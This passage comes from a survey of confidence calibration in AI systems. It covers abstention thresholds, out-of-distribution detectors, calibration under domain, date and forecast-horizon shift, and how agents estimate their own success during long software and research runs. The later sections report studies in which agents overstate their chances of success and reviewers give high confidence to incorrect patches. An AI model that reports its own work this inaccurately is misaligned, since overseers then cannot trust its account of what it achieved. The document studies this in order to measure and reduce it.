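p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. This is Chow's rule with the costs written as test scores.

Training experiments support the idea that rewards affect how often models decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers, and that changing the reward directly controls the trade-off with accuracy. But benchmark incentives can't fully explain the differences between models. Models from different developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet the share of Arctic questions they declined ranged from zero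 to 63%.

Models can still answer too many questions after the incentive to guess is removed. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in 2026, all four models declined more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, their total scores were negative, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. The models were either overestimating their chances or failing to apply the rule.

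### Reading a flat declining rate

On a test that rewards guessing, a model that answers every question in every difficulty tier provides only weak evidence about its confidence. It may be guessing on questions where its confidence is low, or it may be misjudging their difficulty. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by also asking for a confidence figure after each answer. If that figure falls with accuracy, the model's confidence does track difficulty, and its policy of always answering is the likely problem. If both the figure and the share of questions declined stay flat as tasks get harder, misjudged difficulty is more likely.

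Stating a penalty for errors is a sensible control, but the evaluator should not assume the model follows it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that announce the rewards for answering and declining. According to Moon, the models in the study responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors.

Moon tested more directly whether models respond to stated thresholds, using 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so larger models may be better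 at following it.

The prompt's wording can also hide how the decline rate changes with difficulty. If a prompt makes a model decline 91% of all questions, the rate has little room to rise on hard ones. A prompt that brings the rate close to zero can cause a similar problem. The evaluator should try several wordings on a small sample and pick one that produces a moderate rate.

An evaluator can also apply the threshold directly rather than leave it to the model. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, used marked answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and applied the threshold outside the model. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. When the models made their own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction, they answered only 7% to 9% of questions at all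 three thresholds. The outside threshold scored clearly better at 50%, but Moon thinks this more likely came from answering more questions than from choosing them better. The marked answers used for the conversion also came from the same test questions. When Moon set the conversion on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than declining every question.

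## Unfamiliar inputs and distant forecasts

A system can also decline a case because the input is unlike its training data, without judging whether its answer would be right. Researchers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for text, gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. A detector could flag the recipe, and the system could then tell the user that it can't provide a summary.

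Evaluators can also build difficulty tiers for the confidence check by varying how unfamiliar the inputs are. They test the system on inputs similar to its training data, then on sets increasingly unlike that data, and compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Most detectors compute a number for each input and flag the input if the number passes a threshold. The simplest such number is the maximum softmax probability, the network's internal confidence in its top option. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

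A second score, energy, uses the network's raw scores z before it converts them to probabilities:

energy = −log Σ e^(z_k)

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the top option a softmax probability of 67%, and so do scores of 2, 1 and 0. But the energies are −12.4 and −2.4, so if familiar inputs usually get high raw scores, the second input's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar, even though the probabilities are the same. Energy can't be computed from the probabilities alone, because adding the same amount to every score changes the energy but not the probabilities.

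Distance in feature space ignores the output and looks at the activations h inside the network:

distance = smallest value, over classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average activation for training examples of class c, and S describes how activations normally vary around those averages. An input far from every average counts as unfamiliar, even if the network assigns high confidence to its answer.

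Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which here means the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. A detector could have an AUROC of 1.0 in this sense and still provide no information about which answers are wrong.

Many of these scores assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes, as *AP-OOD* points out, but a language model that writes free text has no such list. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on web-scale text has also blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs for language models. Outside evaluators rarely know what the training data contained, so they have to choose material that was probably rare or absent, such as local news in a minor language or events after the training cutoff.

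### Why some networks become certain far from their data

The best-known theoretical result on this subject concerns ReLU networks, a common type of image classifier in the 2010s. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that their confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction away from the data. The proof goes as follows:

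1. Each unit in the network passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network's scores are a linear function of the input, plus a constant.
2. A finite number of units allows only a finite number of patterns. These divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again.
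3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray can pass through only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there.
4. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top class and any other therefore grows in proportion to α. This fails only if two classes tie, which happens in almost no direction unless they have identical v.
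5. Softmax confidence in the top class is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), summed over the other classes. As the gaps grow, it tends to 1.

For example, if two classes have scores that differ by 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the rise, because the gaps still grow without limit as α increases.

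Hein and colleagues tested the result by multiplying the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the multiplied images exceeded the maximum pixel brightness, so they were no longer valid pictures. The theorem doesn't strictly apply within that limit, but when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

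Ordinary unfamiliar pictures produced a milder version of the fault. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle was 91% accurate on new pictures of them, with a mean confidence of 95%. On photographs of house numbers, where none of its ten options could be right, its mean confidence was 80%. Confidence therefore fell by 15 points while accuracy fell by 91, a ratio of 0.16.

### Why the proof does not cover language models

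The proof applies only to inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Text can't be scaled this way because it consists of tokens from a fixed list.

Language models also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that virtually all widely used models apply such a layer just before they compute token scores. This confines the scores to the surface of an ellipsoid (or, strictly, to a region just inside it), so they can't grow indefinitely. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the limit for the usual form of normalisation. The normalised activations have a length of at most g√d, where d is their number and g is the largest multiplier that the layer has learned. If w_j and w_k are the weights that the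 model uses to score tokens j and k, it follows that:

gap between the scores of j and k ≤ g√d × (distance between w_j and w_k)

A limit on the gap rules out the fourth step of the proof, but it still allows very high confidence. With 4,096 activations, √d is 64, so if g and the distance between the weights were both 1, the gap could reach 64. A gap of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence over a single alternative.

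In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their experiments with small networks, those without normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. But an output can level off at a high value as easily as at a low one. The theory also doesn't apply to the confidence a model states in words or numbers.

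### Graded corruption, and drift towards caution

In practice, inputs are more often slightly unfamiliar than infinitely far away. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted two standard collections of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. These levels form a designed difficulty scale, like the fog in the experiment on vision-language models.

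Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant chosen on familiar data, gave a low ECE at low distortion but a significantly higher one at high distortion. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit, while doubling the width of a single network gave none at medium or high distortion. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore no evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data. Researchers still use distorted images to test calibration on unfamiliar data, as in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026).

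Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets, they found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions often drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that means assigning 10% to each, the least confident prediction possible.

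They traced the drift to the way signals pass through a network. Its weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training examples vary. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants the network adds at each layer. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced something close to the cautious prediction. The pattern also appeared in small image networks with layer normalisation.

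This drift can lead a system to decline without any threshold. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each of ten answers (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for declining (0). If it had to make the same predictions for every image, the best ones would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each answer and 0 for declining. As images got noisier, its predictions moved towards these values and it declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right label in its training data.

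But images altered on purpose to fool a network moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it mistook the rough texture for wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that happens to resemble a strong cue can therefore make a network more certain.

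The evidence for text is also thin. It comes from one dataset of product reviews, and the experimenters kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to exaggerate the shift. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have made the predictions more cautious.

The two findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues measured whether predictions become more cautious, while Ovadia and colleagues measured whether confidence still matches accuracy. The network given house numbers fits both findings, since its confidence fell, but by far too little to match its accuracy.

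### A missed shift and a needless alarm

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) showed how unfamiliar questions affect a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The model had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In each test, half the questions were of this kind and half came from one of five other sources, such as news articles. The model correctly answered 81% of the Wikipedia questions, between 40% and 48% of those from four of the other sources, and 18% of those from the fifth.

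The model's internal confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match its drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. Using the same confidence threshold for both therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers right, the model could answer only 48% of a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. A separate classifier, trained to predict errors with the help of examples from another unfamiliar source, raised this to 56%. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 75%.

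When all the questions came from one source, the model's confidence ranked its answers almost as well as the classifier did. The problem appeared only when the same threshold applied to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, so an evaluator who computes AUROC separately for each source would miss it.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading. Kamath and colleagues looked at 100 of the most confident answers marked wrong in one combination of sources, and 62% were acceptable answers missing from the answer key.

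Their results also show why a system should not decline every unfamiliar input. On most of the unfamiliar sources, that would have thrown away 40% or more of the answers for being unfamiliar when they were in fact right. Two faults therefore need separate treatment:

- **The alarm misses an unfamiliar input.** Accuracy has fallen, but confidence stays high and no detector responds. This is flat confidence, and users will act on wrong answers.
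- **The input is unfamiliar, but the system is still accurate.** Confidence should then stay high. A detector that flags such inputs wastes good answers, and an evaluator who expects confidence to fall will raise a false alarm, as with a bad difficulty scale.

Only marked answers can distinguish the two, so the evaluator should mark a sample from each unfamiliar set before judging the confidence.

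### Language models in new domains

Those experiments used small networks that are now obsolete, but recent language models have shown similar problems. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, because it separates a change of language from a change of subject. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 English trivia questions, the same questions translated into Marathi (an Indian language), and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote about local events in the Marathi press. All the events predated the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence.

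| Model and time of asking | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and a modest difference to Claude. On the local questions, both models were much worse calibrated, and their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence stated before answering had an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, little better than chance. Confidence stated after answering was somewhat better, at 0.58 and 0.62.

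A detector that responded to the language would treat both Marathi sets alike. It would raise needless alarms about the translated trivia, where confidence was nearly as good as in English, and fail to single out the local questions, where confidence was poor.

ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so these figures alone don't prove that the models were overconfident. As Kale acknowledges, the local questions also differ from the translated ones in ways besides being local, so the gap may have other causes. For example, people graded the local answers and could give partial credit, while the trivia had an answer key.

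Other recent studies have found similar results, mostly in smaller models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that Mistral-7B was clearly overconfident on unfamiliar data, and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this. *CALIBER* trained models to state accurate confidence on mathematics problems, and their calibration on science and trivia questions also improved but remained imperfect.

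Methods that come with a statistical guarantee can fail too. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to decide how many candidate answers to give, so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee depends on new questions resembling those examples. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the sets often fall short of the chosen rate when new questions come from a different domain. Their remedy is to give more weight to examples that resemble the new question.

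Such remedies work only if confidence carries some information. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) cites earlier work by Hu and colleagues in which the ranking of answers by confidence held up better under a shift than the confidence figures themselves. But the paper found an AUROC of about 0.5 on biomedical questions much harder than usual. At that level, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, so rescaling it won't help.

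### Questions about later events

A shift in date is harder to detect than a new subject because the question can look completely familiar. "What does the latest evidence show about this treatment?" has the same wording in 2024 and 2026, though the answer may have changed. A detector that examines only the input cannot catch the shift, and the model may have seen the old answer many times in training.

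*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, summarises the evidence that models are less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In one test, eight language models were much less accurate on medical questions whose answers had changed, and they often gave the outdated answer. In another, newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on events after their release.

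Models seem to vary in whether they recognise the limit of their knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated events and found that smaller models refused less often when the event came after their training data. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models check academic citations, including citations of papers published after the models' training cutoffs. A recent cutoff was not enough to make a checker reliable, and how developers had trained models to admit ignorance seemed to matter more. Changing only the wording of the prompt shifted the false alarm rate on recent papers by 10 to 37 points, so evaluators shouldn't put much trust in a single figure of this kind.

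To test for date shift, the evaluator can write questions of one type about events in successive months and use the months as difficulty tiers. The developer's stated cutoff is a poor guide to where accuracy will start to fall. *LLMLagBench* found that stated and measured cutoffs could differ by months or even years, and that a single model could have several partial cutoffs. The evaluator should also switch off web search, or treat the model with search as a separate system, because search may let it answer accurately about events after its cutoff.

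### How fast confidence should fall with the horizon

A forecast concerns an event that no training data could contain, and its horizon is the time until the outcome is known. The standard model for how uncertainty grows with the horizon is the random walk, in which a quantity changes each day by an independent random amount. Variances of independent changes add up, so if the standard deviation of one day's change is σ, then:

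standard deviation after h days = √(h × σ²) = σ√h

A forecast interval should therefore be twice as wide at four times the horizon. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either way. With σ = 1, that is ±1.6 after one day, ±3.3 after four and ±6.6 after sixteen. Keeping the interval at ±1.6 throughout is the equivalent of flat confidence, and it would contain the outcome 90% of the time after one day, 59% after four and 32% after sixteen.

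Confidence on yes-or-no questions also falls as forecasts reach further ahead. If the quantity is now 2 above some level, the probability that it will still be above that level is 98% for tomorrow, 84% for four days ahead and 69% for sixteen.

Many quantities don't behave like this. Some revert to an average, as the temperature does when a day is unusually warm for the season. If half of any deviation from the average disappears each day and a new random change with σ = 1 is added, the standard deviation of the forecast is:

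√((1 − 0.25^h) / (1 − 0.25))

This is 1 after one day, 1.15 after four, and 1.15 after sixteen. Intervals of constant width are correct beyond the first few days, so an evaluator who expected them to grow with √h would raise a false alarm.

Questions of the form "Will it happen by this date?" are another exception, because a later date gives the event more time to happen. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens is 2% within a month, 22% within a year, 70% within five years and 91% within ten. A forecaster who picks the more likely answer should be 98% confident in "no" for one month and 78% for one year, then 70% confident in "yes" for five years and 91% for ten. Confidence should fall until about three years, when the chance reaches 50%, and then rise again.

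Forecasts of the same event by different dates can also be checked against each other before the outcome is known. The probability that something happens by 2030 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2028. If a system gives a lower figure for the later date, at least one of its figures is wrong.

### What forecasting tests have found

The most direct evidence on forecast horizons comes from models that predict numerical series. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested general-purpose models of this kind on six datasets and found that both accuracy and calibration generally got worse the further ahead the models forecast. On one dataset, though, calibration stayed equally good up to 64 steps ahead, and on another, of glucose readings, the models were less accurate than a naive forecast but still well calibrated.

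An average over all forecast horizons can hide large errors. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case in which the share of outcomes inside the forecast intervals was off by up to 38 percentage points at some times of day, but the errors cancelled out over the 48 steps of the forecast. Evaluators should therefore compute this share separately for each horizon.

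Language models that forecast news and politics are harder to assess. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models of the time on questions from a prediction market, filtered by date to keep the outcomes out of their training data. All five were overconfident, with an expected calibration error between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one did better than a simple base rate. These results show poor calibration on future events in general, but not whether calibration gets worse for events further in the future.

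*LEAP* (2026) compared two ways of turning the same evidence into probabilities, for forecasts 7, 30 and 60 days ahead. In the first, a model reads all the evidence and states a forecast directly. In the second, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines the judgements. The direct forecasts were more overconfident than the combined ones at every horizon, by 13 points at 7 days and 23 points at 60 days. According to the paper, the direct forecasts still strongly favoured one option even as the evidence became more indirect.

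That suggests flat confidence, but the published figures don't prove it, because they give only the differences between the two methods. *LEAP* counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so its measure of overconfidence can't be negative, and the direct forecasts must have scored at least 23 points at 60 days. The figures don't show whether they scored lower at 7 days, because the difference could also have widened if the combined forecasts improved. The three horizons also contained different questions, which may have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

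*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted the Brier scores of language models and a prediction market against the time left before the outcome. Scores for both generally improved as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market responded to late news faster and was more accurate near the end. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should score worse at longer horizons, because less information is available, so this pattern doesn't indicate a fault in the models' confidence.

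A better test would ask the same questions at several horizons, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did. It posed each of its prediction-market questions as of five dates between the market's opening and the outcome, for 1,610 forecasts in all. It told the model only the market's original closing date. Some markets close early because the event has happened, so the actual closing date could have revealed the answer. An evaluator can treat each horizon in such data as a difficulty tier and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each. The five forecasts of one question share a single outcome, so the bootstrap should resample whole questions.

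## Confidence over long agent tasks

An evaluator can also ask an AI agent to forecast whether its own work will succeed. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and one complete attempt at a task is called a run. Long runs need two separate checks. The first is whether the agent's confidence drops from short tasks to long ones by as much as its success rate does. The second is whether its confidence falls during a run when the work is going wrong. An agent can do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, it might correctly give long tasks a 30% chance of success on average, yet still report 30% after a mistake that has made success impossible.

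### How errors accumulate

If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, and must get all n steps right, then:

P(success) = p^n

With the 99% per-step reliability from the earlier example, an agent completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. An agent that is only slightly overconfident about single steps can be badly overconfident about long tasks. If this agent believes its steps are 99.5% reliable, it will expect to complete 95% of 10-step tasks, which is 5 points too high, and 61% of 100-step tasks, which is 24 points too high.

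The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs an error. Both assumptions are often wrong. An agent that notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors cuts its effective failure rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, and completes 90% of hundred-step tasks. The completion rate also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If half of all tasks have no risky steps and the other half have a 2% failure rate per step, the average success rate is still 99% per step, but the agent completes 57% of hundred-step tasks, compared with the formula's 37%.

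Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point for METR's curves of success against task length. Success on long tasks falls more slowly than a single constant failure rate would predict. This could happen because agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as some analysts concluded. Unless the curve is too steep, it could also happen if every task had a constant failure rate and some tasks had higher rates than others, so the curve alone can't show whether the failure rate changes during a run.

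Making a task longer can also make its steps harder. Zhao had two small open models compute chains of numbers, where each step multiplies the last result by one given number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. Much of the loss seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

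Errors may also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate of later steps in models that did not reason at length before acting. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, was still fairly accurate at turn 100. Since repairs raise the success rate on long tasks and these other effects lower it, evaluators should measure success at each length instead of calculating it from the formula.

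### Confidence before the agent starts

Agents seem to lower their confidence on harder tasks, based on one recent comparison. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three open models on two sets of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt and the approximate mean confidence, calculated from the published gaps between the two.

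| Model | Success, easier set | Confidence, easier set | Success, harder set | Confidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Confidence fell by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points for each point of success lost, a much better result than most chat models achieved on LifeEval. All three models were still overconfident on both sets, by between 13 and 41 points. The two sets differ in more than task length, so the result concerns difficulty in general rather than length alone.

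A good average slope can hide complete failures on individual tasks. On one task in the harder set, which involved token authentication for a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

### What confidence should do during a run

One might expect a good agent's confidence to fall steadily over a long run, but its average should not fall at all. At any step t, a calibrated agent's confidence is:

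c_t = P(the run succeeds | everything that has happened up to step t)

The average of c_t over all runs equals the overall success rate at every step, for the same reason that calibrated confidence has the same average before and after an answer.

Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, and the agent can't tell beforehand which ones will. It should start every run with 40% confidence. Halfway through, 50 runs look promising, and 35 of these later succeed. The other 50 look bad, and 5 of these later succeed. At the halfway point, the agent should therefore report 70% confidence in the promising runs and 10% in the rest.

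| | Runs that succeed | Runs that fail | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence at the start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mean confidence halfway | 62.5% | 25% | 40% |

If mean confidence over all runs falls as the task proceeds, the agent was too confident at the start or is not confident enough later. High confidence in a run that later fails is not always a fault, because nothing may have gone visibly wrong yet. The evaluator needs to see a growing gap in confidence between the runs that succeed and the runs that fail.

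### Doubt that ignores the outcome

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a gap in three leading models from the winter of 2025–26. The models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects that typically involve several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the run, based on the task and the code; at three points during the run, based on the work so far; and after the run, based on the finished patch. This agent could read files but not run code or tests.

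| Model | Actual success | Confidence before | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, so they were little help in telling one task from another. GPT's and Claude's were slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64.

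Confidence fell during the run for all three models. For Claude it fell in 97% of runs, and for GPT in 71%. Confidence dropped just as much in successful runs as in failing ones, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". They report that average confidence in successes and failures stayed within 5 points throughout. Someone who sees confidence drop in a single failing run therefore can't conclude from the drop alone that the model has noticed the problem.

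Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). By the last checkpoint its mean confidence was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident. Its AUROC meanwhile fell from 0.62 to 0.52. An evaluator who looked only at overconfidence would have seen a large improvement between the first and second checkpoints, from 31 points to 10, just as the estimates lost most of their power to separate successful runs from failed ones.

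Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the run. But with only 22 successes, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way, so 0.64 is barely distinguishable from chance. GPT and Claude had 35 and 27 successes, which are also too few to rule out a modest signal.

The jump in confidence after the run should be interpreted carefully because the question had changed. During the run, the estimating agent looked for signs of confusion in the work so far, while afterwards it reviewed only the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In a task involving a browser's dark mode, the estimate before the run was 45% because the model might not find the exact name of a setting. After the run, the reviewer gave an 82% estimate to a tidy but incorrect patch.

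### Asking the agent to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer, which assesses the work after the run, to look for bugs and gaps before estimating the chance of success. One patch that failed was a one-line addition meant to fix a missing field in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer thought the addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the code would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

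Across all tasks the new prompt lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Any prompt that lowers an overconfident model's estimates will improve its calibration, so these drops alone don't show better judgement. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the prompt added information by comparing how far it lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect patches.

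| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for incorrect patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates for correct and incorrect patches alike. A standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates, with no new prompt, brought the ECE to 0.01, and always stating 35% would give about the same ECE. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on incorrect patches, which suggests that searching for bugs uncovered some real ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

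The same comparison works for any change that seems to improve an agent's confidence. If confidence drops by the same amount for successes and failures, the agent has become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the two.

### Agents that decide which jobs to take

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on somewhat older models. In the first, GPT, Claude and Llama models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily with capability among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

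In the second experiment, the model received nine offers of work in a row, each to write one Python function. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. It had access to the earlier offers and their outcomes. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the tasks it could solve would have earned it an average of 50 cents per offer.

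Every model's mean confidence stayed above 50%, even after the model had seen that it failed about half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its confidence only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of offers, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

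These models had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, as measured by AUROC. They already had some ability to rank the tasks but didn't use it when they accepted nearly everything. A model earns 20 cents per offer if it accepts 70% of the jobs it can do and 30% of those it can't, even if it ranks them no better than before.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated confidence matched their behaviour, and in this setting it mostly did. For nearly all decisions, the models accepted offers when their stated confidence was above some threshold and declined when it was below. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

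Two features of the design probably made the models look better than they would in practice. The models had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The jobs also came from tasks that either all the tested models had solved or all had failed, with a slight adjustment for two later models, and these tasks should be easier to tell apart than borderline ones.

### Confidence that rises in failing runs

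In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked models' confidence during longer runs. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings, attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the task. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

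All the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that later succeeded, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly in runs that later failed, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures as they worked. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

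Claude's confidence therefore rose over a run in one study and collapsed in the other. Barkan and colleagues tested Sonnet versions and Kaddour and colleagues tested Opus 4.5, but the difference in method may matter more than the difference in models. In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the agent rated its own progress as it worked, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model inspect the work for signs of trouble. Evaluators should try both methods on the same runs before treating rising or falling confidence as a fixed trait of a model family.

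### Research agents and path switching

Online research is a different kind of long task, because the agent can abandon a bad idea without losing much. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, with search tools on 646 difficult questions from three benchmarks. Each model tried each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and reported a confidence figure at every step.

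At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all five were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined the five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

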